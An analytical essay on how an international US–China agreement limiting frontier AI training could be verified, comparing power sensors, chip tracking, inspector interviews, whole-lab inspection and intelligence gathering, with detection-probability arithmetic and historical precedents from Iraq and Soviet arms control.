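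On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed the declared capacity because hidden work may use a faster number format. The worst case may be impossible to achieve in practice, but a schedule designed to fool the meter hid at least 41 per cent. A power meter alone therefore gives little information about the amount of hidden work.

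Technical verification becomes more useful if the verifier can confirm the declared work by re-running parts of it. The owner saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The verifier picks a few at random, repeats the training from each to the next with the declared code and data, and checks that the result roughly matches the saved copy. With re-running and the tightest restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the most work that could be hidden fell to 5.9 per cent of capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that still equals the capacity of 5,900 chips, and Baker and colleagues count the use of a few thousand over several months as large-scale.

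An owner might get around re-running by faking records of training that never happened, and researchers have done only limited tests of defences against this. Re-running also requires computers that both sides trust with the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and run the machines in an inner room, while the owner controls the outer room and searches everyone who leaves. They list building such facilities as work still to be done.

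### Tracking chips and searching from above

Taps and sensors help only in data centres that the verifier knows about. To find the others, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Developers can increasingly spread training over several sites, so many modest data centres could be used as one large one. Chips are easier to track because only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

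The verifier would register each chip at the factory and then randomly check chips until their owners destroyed them, perhaps using cameras and serial numbers that are hard to fake. One of the few manufacturers, SMIC, is Chinese, so inspectors would need lasting access to Chinese factories. An unregistered production line could defeat the system.

Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new to export controls but possible with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Even a correct location does not show what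 the chip is doing.

Chips already in use leave the bigger gap in verification because nobody registered them at the factory. They include the million or so that *How to Catch a GPU* expects to remain unaccounted for.

Satellites are the most mature of these tools, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement. Satellite images, including infrared ones, may reveal a suspicious building that inspectors could then visit. A state could try to avoid detection by building underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. This would require extra contractors, each of whom could report it, but in the earlier model another 100 informed people would raise the closed state's yearly chance of a report only from 13 to about 18 per cent.

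An agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on visits by human inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors, while only four include devices on or beside the chips.

### Which reports the devices could replace

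| Violation | What an insider could reveal | What could replace the report | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centre or stock of chips | Its location, purpose and suppliers | Chip tracking; satellite images followed by a visit; chips that need a licence | Chips sold before tracking began; secret production; many small sites |
| Undeclared use of a known data centre | Which jobs the owner left out of the declaration, and who ordered them | Power sensors with re-running; network taps; signed chip records | A small share of a very large site's capacity; undetected tampering |
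| False declaration about a training run | How the real model, data or code differs from the declaration | Re-running random parts; signed chip records; tests of the model on trusted computers | Convincing fakes; dangerous abilities that the tests miss |
| Banned research that needs little computing power | The idea under study and the purpose of the experiment | Automated review of code and training on monitored chips | Work on a few unregistered chips; ideas that researchers have not yet tested at scale |

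Verification devices could best replace insiders in detecting undeclared use of a known data centre, because the verifier knows where to put them and a large run leaves many traces. False declarations are harder for them to detect. Re-running the training can confirm that the declared data produced the model, but an engineer might know that the company chose that data to hide the model's purpose.

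Verification devices mostly help with hidden data centres indirectly, by making chips harder to divert, so an insider who knows the address of one is still unusually valuable.

### Research that needs only a few chips

The first three violations involve large amounts of computing power. An agreement might also ban research into better ways to train AI, because otherwise a limit on computation would matter less each year. The technical layers largely fail to detect this research because they are meant for projects with thousands of chips.

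*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the technical advances used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A cluster of that size would fit in an ordinary office, and no known method could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

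Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, however, so a covert team would eventually want to test its best ideas at scale. If it used a large monitored cluster, reviewers could check the training code for methods that were not publicly known before the ban. AI systems could do most of this reading and report only suspected violations, which would protect company secrets. The owner would still have to prove that the reviewers saw all the code, and a state with its own secret cluster could avoid the review.

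People are easier to track than ideas. The paper estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers could advance frontier AI. Its informal guess is that a legal ban would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, mostly because people and companies usually obey the law. This is plausible for companies and universities, but less so for scientists whose own state orders them to break the ban, because that state would be very unlikely to prosecute them.

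According to the paper, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most promising ways to find covert projects. So a verifier would most need insiders for the violation that devices are least able to detect, and closed states are better at keeping insiders quiet. Technical verification does very little to make up for their silence here, which is a good reason not to make an agreement depend on a research ban.

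### How much the devices have to catch

Where devices do work, it is possible to estimate how good they must be. Let h be the chance that insiders expose a violation and t the chance that the technical layer detects it. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (1 − h)(1 − t)

In the earlier model, insiders have a 13 per cent chance of exposing a violation known to 287 people in the closed state and a 94 per cent chance in the open one. Insiders in the closed state therefore miss 87 per cent of such violations. For insiders and devices together to detect 90 per cent, the devices may miss at most 0.10/0.87, or about 12 per cent, so they must catch about 88 per cent. To raise the closed state's total to the open state's 94 per cent, the devices must themselves catch about 94 per cent.

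These figures hardly depend on how quiet the closed state's insiders are. If the chance of a report were 3 per cent, as one reading of the Soviet germ programme suggested, or even zero, the devices would have to catch about 90 per cent of violations to reach an overall detection rate of 90 per cent. Only a very optimistic estimate lowers that requirement much. If the chance were 76 per cent, as a supporter of an agreement might claim, the devices would need to catch 58 per cent. Negotiators can therefore mostly skip the argument about whether Chinese engineers would dare to report violations and focus on whether the devices can catch nine in ten.

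Verification can combine several devices. Two independent devices that each catch 66 per cent of violations would together catch 88 per cent. Baker and colleagues call their layers of verification "largely independent", but two sensors that share a supplier or a faulty component could easily fail together.

A high average chance of detection across different kinds of violation would also be misleading. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. The table shows this for a closed state. Its device figures are guesses for a future system that mostly works.

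| Violation | People who know | Insiders report | Devices detect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centre | 5,000 | 92% | 50% | 96% |
| Undeclared use of a known data centre | 287 | 13% | 90% | 91% |
| False declaration | 50 | 2.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Small banned research project | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |

The hidden data centre looks surprisingly risky for the violator because so many people have to build and supply it, but this result depends heavily on the reporting rate. At the rate estimated for cleared Soviet staff, the chance that any of 5,000 people reports it would fall to roughly 40 per cent, and the total chance of detection would fall to about 70 per cent.

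The small research project almost always escapes detection, but it gives the violator much less than a trained frontier model would. To use the results at full scale, a state would have to take one of the riskier routes next. Small gains could still accumulate. Baker and colleagues expect a given level of AI capability to need less computing power over time, so the same undetected 5 per cent of a large site would be more useful in five years than it is today.

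### Enough detection on both sides

An agreement does not need the devices to raise detection in the closed state to 94 per cent. If both countries installed devices that catch 88 per cent of violations, total detection would be 90 per cent in the closed state and over 99 per cent in the open one. The gap would shrink from 81 percentage points to 9, though the open state would still be more exposed.

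Washington would have little reason to mind the remaining nine-point gap in detection. By the earlier deterrence formula, a state with a 90 per cent chance of being caught can expect to gain from cheating only if success is worth more than nine times what it would lose if caught. With insiders alone, the closed state would cheat unless the loss was at least 6.5 times the gain. A year without an alarm would also lower a 20 per cent suspicion of Chinese cheating to about 2.4 per cent, compared with 18 per cent with insiders alone. The greater exposure of American violations would not reduce these benefits.

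Insisting that each side have an equal chance of detecting the other's violations could make the United States less safe. The easiest way to equalise those chances would be to silence American insiders. The United States would then know no more about China than before, and China would lose the reassurance that American openness provides.

How much verification is enough may differ between open and authoritarian states, depending on what each expects to gain from cheating and how quickly its rival could respond. Devices have an advantage in speed, because a sensor can raise an alarm within seconds, whereas the figures for insiders cover reports made at any time within a year.

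China also needs adequate detection, and it cannot count on American insiders indefinitely. If the United States classified or automated its frontier work, China would need verification devices to make up for missing insider reports, as the United States already does.

### When the devices need honest staff

This arithmetic assumes that insiders and devices fail independently. Baker and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that when they argue that whistleblowers and interviews would strengthen technical verification, because anyone who helped a state defeat the devices could report the tampering. They present this as a benefit of combining methods, which it is in an open state, but the devices lose much of this protection in a closed state that silences its staff.

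Suppose that successful tampering blinds a device completely, and that the device itself reveals half of all attempts. In the open state, insiders have a 94 per cent chance of exposing the scheme, so the total chance of discovery is about 97 per cent. In the closed state, the total with the same device is only 57 per cent, because insiders there are much less likely to talk. To raise that total to 90 per cent, the device would have to reveal about 88 per cent of attempts on its own.

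Tampering requires more accomplices, which makes a report somewhat more likely. In the closed state, fifty more people would raise the chance from 13 to about 16 per cent, so the device would still have to detect about 88 per cent of attempts.

Kimpson's sensor can depend on honest staff even if nobody tampers with it. Inspectors first have to record what permitted work looks like on the owner's chips. If the operator secretly ran training during that recording, the monitor could learn to accept it and later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, which Kimpson calls a silent failure. A test that deliberately ran known training to check that the monitor flagged it exposed one kind of silent failure, but such a test would not expose every kind. An honest technician who knew what was running during the recording could simply tell the inspectors.

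A government that is good at controlling its staff is probably also good at defeating detection devices. Suppose that half of possible secret projects are well run, with a 1 per cent chance of a report and a 78 per cent chance of technical detection. The other half are badly run, with a 26 per cent chance of a report and a 98 per cent chance of technical detection. The average chances are still about 13 per cent for a report and 88 per cent for technical detection, and the overall chance of detection by either route falls only slightly, to 88 per cent. But a well-run project's overall chance of detection is only 78 per cent, and a capable government would probably expect its own project to be well run.

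The devices therefore need to meet a stricter standard than a high detection rate in a laboratory. Testers should assume that everyone at the site works for the violator, including the technicians, the guards and the managers who answer inspectors' questions. A trial in an American data centre could be misleadingly successful if it relied on ordinary employees to notice a broken seal or an unexplained visit. The testers should control the building, have months to prepare, and try to interfere with installation and calibration as well as normal operation.

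The verifier's own people should install the devices, record what permitted work looks like, and repeat the recording without warning. The devices should also fail in ways the verifier notices, and a lost signal or broken seal should count as an alarm until someone explains it. This would cause more false alarms and more disputes with the host government. Cankaya and colleagues' design meets part of the standard, because both sides can observe what the device sends. Someone must still check that no other cable leaves the building, and in a closed state that person cannot be a local employee.

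## Inspections and interviews that do not depend on volunteers

Inspectors in a closed state cannot rely on local employees to guard monitoring devices or to volunteer information that only people know. Instead of waiting for a Chinese engineer to come forward, they could interview engineers who have not volunteered, read their work records, or question people abroad who know about the project. Each method would weaken at least one barrier that keeps insiders quiet, but most would also bring Chinese officials closer to American secrets.

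### Visits that everyone makes

A Chinese engineer who visits an inspectors' office alone attracts the security service's attention just by going there. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party regularly send its relevant staff to a building the verifier controls, perhaps an office near the laboratory. Every visit would last equally long, so someone watching the door could not tell which visitors had reported a secret cluster.

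The inspected state could leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. The verifier could compare the visitors with the names on published papers, test whether they know what their jobs require, and check that the headcount is plausible. An impostor could also report that his government had sent him. Having every employee visit would be impractical at the largest suppliers. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so Baker and colleagues propose mostly inviting those closest to the relevant work.

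Nobody would invite the staff of an undeclared military institute, but the visits might still reach people who had turned down a job there, supplied it with equipment, or noticed that several colleagues had left at the same time.

Suppose the visits raised a closed-state insider's chance of finding a safe channel from the earlier model's 20 per cent to 90 per cent. Suppose also that letting visitors read their employer's declarations raised their chance of recognising a violation from 50 to 90 per cent. Each insider's chance of making a useful report would rise from 0.05 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, even if insiders were no braver than before. The table also shows the effect of the same two changes in the open state.

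| People who know | State | Chance of a report without visits | Chance of a report with visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Open | 40% | 87% |
| 50 | Closed | 2.5% | 18% |
| 287 | Open | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 287 | Closed | 13% | 69% |

With 287 informed people, the visits narrow the gap between the two states from 81 percentage points to 31. With 50, they widen it from 37 to 69, because more Americans are willing to report and the visits help them do so. A critic who wanted equal exposure would have to reject the visits for small projects, even though they would make a report from the closed state about seven times more likely.

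These gains depend on the closed state doing nothing in response. A government that knew its engineers would regularly meet alone with foreign inspectors would choose them more carefully and intimidate them more. If the share willing to speak then fell from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report from 287 people would be 11 per cent, slightly lower than without the visits.

The government could also question everyone afterwards. Baker and colleagues want the two sides to agree on what inspectors may ask, partly so that employers can ask their staff whether inspectors pressed them for secrets. This would protect American companies, but it would also give Chinese security officers an accepted reason to ask each engineer what happened in the interview.

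The visits need not reveal many technical secrets, because employees could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look without handing over models, data or code. The greater danger for the United States is the recruitment of spies. Officials from a body with Chinese members would repeatedly meet leading American engineers in private, and could learn which of them were in debt or angry with their employers. China could make the same complaint about American officials. Inspectors from other countries could hold the meetings instead, though each side would probably question their independence.

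### The right to question Iraqi scientists

The best-documented test of private interviews under a repressive government took place in Iraq. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to question anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without Iraqi officials present, and to help interviewees and their families travel abroad. On paper, these powers were stronger than most current proposals for AI.

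Few Iraqis agreed to private interviews at first. UNMOVIC, the UN commission looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had asked 13 people but had held no private interviews, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. Some insisted on having a witness. One senior scientist came alone but still declined to be interviewed on UNMOVIC's terms (UN News' *As Security Council hears update of Iraq arms probe, UN monitors continue*). A nuclear expert in Mosul refused to meet inspectors alone but talked to them for two hours and 40 minutes with an Iraqi monitor in the room. The Iraqi foreign ministry said he had answered every question (Dawn's *Scientists refuse to meet UN in private*).

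UNMOVIC held its first three private interviews without a tape recorder on 6 and 7 February 2003, Reuters reported, a week before the chief inspector, Hans Blix, was due to address the Security Council. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes interviews lasting two and a half to four hours. On 7 March, Blix told the council that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for interviews and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the past week. By then a large American army was waiting in Kuwait, and few inspectorates will ever have that much pressure behind them.

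The nuclear inspectors had a similar experience. According to an account quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the war, Iraq listed 430 key technical staff, and the inspectors interviewed 17 at places of their own choosing. The interviewees first demanded an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if the conversation was taped. Two eventually spoke in private without a tape. Most of the interviews still helped the inspectors significantly.

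UNMOVIC regarded the tape recorder as a way to intimidate scientists, which it probably was. But a tape could also protect a scientist by proving that he had revealed nothing. After an untaped meeting, he had only his word. Visits for everyone would have the same drawback as untaped meetings, since they would hide who spoke but nobody could prove he had stayed silent. They would still be safer than the Iraqi interviews, because a government can punish one suspect much more easily than 300.

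American officials took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles or active weapons programmes, so the scientists who refused had mostly not been protecting a secret arsenal. Roughly three-quarters of the scientists UNMOVIC asked had refused. Suppose the same share would refuse under any frightening government that is complying, and 90 per cent would refuse under one that is cheating. One refusal should then raise the estimated chance of cheating from 20 per cent to only about 23 per cent.

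For the same reason, the 2003 interviews cannot show whether a scientist with a real secret would have revealed it. Earlier UN inspectors did face scientists with a real secret. From 1991, Iraqi scientists and officials told them that Iraq had never made germ weapons, and kept to this story until 1995, when the inspectors had strong evidence from elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be effective because interviews have strong precedent. But the Iraqi precedent seems to show only that interviews help inspectors who already have documents and a specific discrepancy to ask about, and that they seldom make anyone confess to a secret that inspectors have no other sign of.

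Some AI proposals would bring back the government observer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. It would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and would let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes a similar safeguard. An American engineer questioned by Chinese officials might welcome an American official in the room, but a Chinese engineer interviewed in front of a Chinese official would be in much the same position as the expert in Mosul. An observer from a third country could prevent misconduct without reporting to the engineer's government.

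Lie detectors would not solve the problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their own staff, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that scientists have not established that the tests work as a screening tool. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research into better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

### Interviews abroad and asylum

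Interviewing scientists in Geneva or Singapore would remove the hidden microphones and the risk of arrest at the door. Iraq effectively ruled out such trips in January 2003, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003). The Bush administration pressed UNMOVIC to encourage defections, and some American officials wanted to take scientists out of Iraq by force. Blix replied that his inspectors were "not going to abduct anybody" (Nadis, in *Spiriting away scientists*).

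An engineer who agrees to be interviewed in Geneva still has to go home, and she can be pressured through her husband and parents in Hangzhou. The draft treaty therefore extends its protection to relatives and close associates. Governments that signed would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or a similar status, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit. Retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment, would violate the treaty.

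Its notes cite as precedents a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, plus their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The United States didn't need Moscow's consent to pass either law, and it could likewise offer asylum to Chinese engineers without a treaty. China's signature would mainly add permission for them to leave, which Beijing would probably resist most. The notes also acknowledge that payments to whistleblowers might look like "paying citizens to defect".

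The asylum clause would cover American insiders as well as Chinese ones. Edward Snowden, who disclosed the PRISM surveillance programme, fled to Hong Kong and then Moscow in 2013, and many American politicians consider him a traitor. Few senators would want to promise someone like him safe passage to Beijing. An American AI researcher who moved there could also bring years of knowledge about training methods, whatever the treaty said about documents.

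A Chinese engineer would also have reason to distrust the draft. It requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the US and Chinese governments. This sharing is presumably meant to reassure each government that the body is not hiding evidence. But a report on a secret cluster in Inner Mongolia could then reach the Chinese government with enough detail to identify its author. The treaty would need an explicit exception for anything that could reveal a source.

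People sometimes speak freely once they are abroad. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. He told UN inspectors a good deal about the programmes and said that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. The claim about destruction was largely correct, but Western governments paid far more attention to what he said about past programmes. He returned to Iraq six months later after the government promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

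### Inspectors inside the laboratories

An engineer who would never report her employer may still describe a forbidden training run in her work log, because her manager needs to know how it went. Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, want inspectors to read those logs. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, calls the proposal whole-lab inspection.

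The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change any of it. AI systems could search this material and flag suspicious items for a person to check. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record much of it, including employees' screens and keystrokes, so a company would mainly have to give inspectors read-only accounts.

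Resident inspection depends least on anyone's courage and needs no new technology. It could also enforce rules that a power sensor can't check, such as a ban on letting AI systems start training runs on their own. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, but they work for the American government, while inspectors under an AI agreement would work for a rival.

These inspections would expose an enormous amount of secret information. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal most of it anyway, by bribing or threatening employees, hacking networks or planting spyware in hardware. They are right that secrecy at AI companies is weak, but theft is slow and incomplete, while an inspector with access to the code could search all of it as soon as it changed. The secrets would matter most if the agreement collapsed, because each side could then race using the other's methods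 as well as its own.

Choussat and Khoja leave out a better argument for Washington. If China already learns a lot about American laboratories while the United States has lost many of its sources in China, the United States would gain more new information from mutual inspection than China would. The value of inspection to the United States would depend on how far ahead American companies were, since the side in the lead gives away more than it receives.

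Whole-lab inspection covers only laboratories that a state declares. A Chinese company could keep honest logs while a separate team in a military institute used the same ideas. Choussat and Khoja would look for such projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This approach faces the same difficulties as chip tracking, including accounting for chips already sold.

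China would probably raise the same objections to inspections and interviews that it raised in a long dispute over company accounts. For more than a decade, it refused to let American regulators inspect the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese securities law forbids foreign regulators from investigating directly on Chinese territory. But in 2020 Congress threatened to expel the companies from American exchanges, and in August 2022 Beijing agreed to a compromise. American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, reading audit files and questioning the firms' staff.

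Hong Kong is Chinese territory, so the site was not neutral, and auditors know much less about military secrets than AI engineers do. Still, the case shows that China can let foreigners question its citizens when refusing would do it enough harm.

Choussat and Khoja suggest harsher pressure if either country refuses, including export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. Such threats could backfire, because a Chinese official who expected sabotage would see a foreign inspector in the data centre as someone choosing targets.

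### Suppliers' staff in other countries

Some of the people who could notice a secret Chinese project live outside China. According to the draft treaty's notes, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory those chips use. The treaty's protections would cover suppliers and contractors as well as a violator's own employees.

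A Dutch engineer who services machines in Shanghai can fly home and report what she saw. If 20 such people were each as likely to report as an American insider, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 18 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 287 insiders in the closed state. But suppliers usually know only what a customer bought and where it went, not what the customer computes. They could help expose a hidden data centre or chip factory, but would rarely recognise a false declaration about a training run.

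Foreign suppliers' invoices may be more useful than their testimony. In 1995, evidence from foreign suppliers finally undermined Iraq's story about germ weapons by showing that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. A Chinese official would find it harder to explain away a shipping record that matches the customer's payment than to dismiss an anonymous engineer as a spy.

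As American export controls cut China off from foreign chips and machines, its AI projects rely more on domestic suppliers, whose staff live under Chinese law. The controls may slow Chinese AI, but they may also remove some of the outsiders best placed to observe it.

The same foreign companies supply American laboratories, so their employees could reveal lawful American orders and chip designs too. China would probably object that most of these companies are based in countries allied with the United States, or in Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. China could reasonably ask to see the documents behind any accusation from the companies' employees.

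### Intelligence services

Spying needs no clause in an agreement and no permission from the inspected party. Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate layer of verification, and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. They would leave spying to states, because an international body that spied would expose its members to new risks. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States.

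This layer gets around the insider's fear of official channels, but not her fear of being caught. Agencies can also look for signs that no individual has to report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests tracking spending on chip rentals and hiring, and reading published research. A lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

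Intelligence gathering could easily widen the asymmetry, and its findings would be awkward to share with an inspectorate that has Chinese staff. The draft treaty would forbid governments from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, using language borrowed from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. It would not make human spying lawful, and an engineer working for the CIA in Beijing would be in as much danger as before.

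### Inspection and espionage, as Moscow and Beijing described them

Soviet governments did not always reject foreign inspectors. According to Kokeyev and Androsov's *Verification* (1990), an account of the Soviet position written from inside the foreign ministry, Moscow proposed international inspections in 1928 wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of a violation. Another draft that year would have staffed the control commissions with legislators and workers' representatives, and kept out career officers and the owners of arms factories. Most Western governments rejected the plans. Washington had already told its negotiators that it would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies.

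The positions reversed after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the Soviet Union did not want inspectors collecting intelligence while no disarmament was taking place. It rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies plan on the same grounds. Kokeyev and Androsov write that persistent Western demands for inspection turned this distrust into "a stable bias". They admit that the bias no longer made sense after the two sides reached rough parity around 1970, and that it made other governments doubt Soviet sincerity.

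They were defending Mikhail Gorbachev's new policy of openness, so they had reason to criticise his predecessors. Their account also makes Moscow seem more open than it was, because the secret germ weapons programme was still running when the account was published. But their explanation of the earlier refusals is plausible. A state that is behind has more to fear from revealing where its weapons are, and China is behind the United States in advanced chips. If Beijing reasons the same way, it may resist inspections less as that gap closes.

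The Soviet Union argued that the extent of inspection should match the extent of disarmament. A bargain on AI could follow the same principle, starting with visits to a few large data centres and allowing access to code and staff only once both sides had accepted strict limits on training.

China has its own grievance about intelligence and inspections. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, with American experts advising. The inspectors found none of the chemicals. China's foreign ministry demanded an apology and compensation, but the United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith. When China objected in 1996 to using human intelligence to check the nuclear test ban, it had a recent example of how such information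 could be wrong.

### What a report should set in motion

A carefully drafted agreement could limit the damage from another such mistake. The simplest rule is that an insider's report can trigger an inspection but cannot prove a violation. An open state gains most from this rule because it will face more false reports.

Under the draft treaty, credible information could lead to a challenge inspection, and inspectors approved by both sides would have to be given access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. A day is too short to dismantle a data centre but long enough to delete files. A more serious weakness is that the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

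Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Yet *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that no member has ever used this right, perhaps partly because it means publicly accusing another government. An AI agreement could make an inspection automatic whenever a report contained certain details, such as a location and a type of violation. This would remove both the need for an accusation and the possibility of a veto.

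Automatic inspections would still burden the open state more. In the earlier example, with 100 AI projects in each country, insiders' reports produced about 14 apparent violations in the open state and 7 in the closed one, although the closed state cheated four times as often. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Negotiators could instead require exactly 20 in each, starting with the sites insiders had reported and choosing the rest at random. The open state would then have about 6 random inspections and the closed state about 13. If inspectors always detected violations at the sites they visited, they would find about five out of 20 in the closed state, up from about three. Random selection would not help with undeclared sites, because they would not be on the list of sites to choose from.

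Stronger measures should require more than an insider's report. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an emergency a verifier could demand that a country switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. If one such report were enough, American companies would face more of these shutdowns than Chinese ones, and a rival could cause them by planting false reports.

A second rule would prevent inspectors from treating a lack of insider reports as evidence of compliance. Without it, a closed state could cite a year without reports as evidence of good behaviour. Both countries would have to pass scheduled inspections and technical checks to receive a clean finding. As the Iraqi case shows, refusing an interview should not count as evidence of guilt, but it should lead inspectors to look for the same information another way. The rule would apply only to official findings, so Beijing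 could still privately take reassurance from a lack of reports by American insiders, as Washington would want.

Rules for equal access are the hardest to write. If each side could interview 200 of the other's engineers for an hour each, the Americans would probably say more, so China would learn more than the United States. Extra interviews for the United States could make up for this, but China would be very unlikely to accept them.

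Negotiators can at least make sure that the rule covers similar work on both sides. The draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter more to national security. This would make the treaty easier for both armed forces to accept, but a government that moved its frontier AI into a military institute would face lighter inspection than one that left it with private companies. Access should therefore depend on how many chips a site has and what they can do, regardless of who owns the site. American officials would then have to let foreign inspectors into some of their own secret data centres, which may be as hard to negotiate in Washington as in Beijing.
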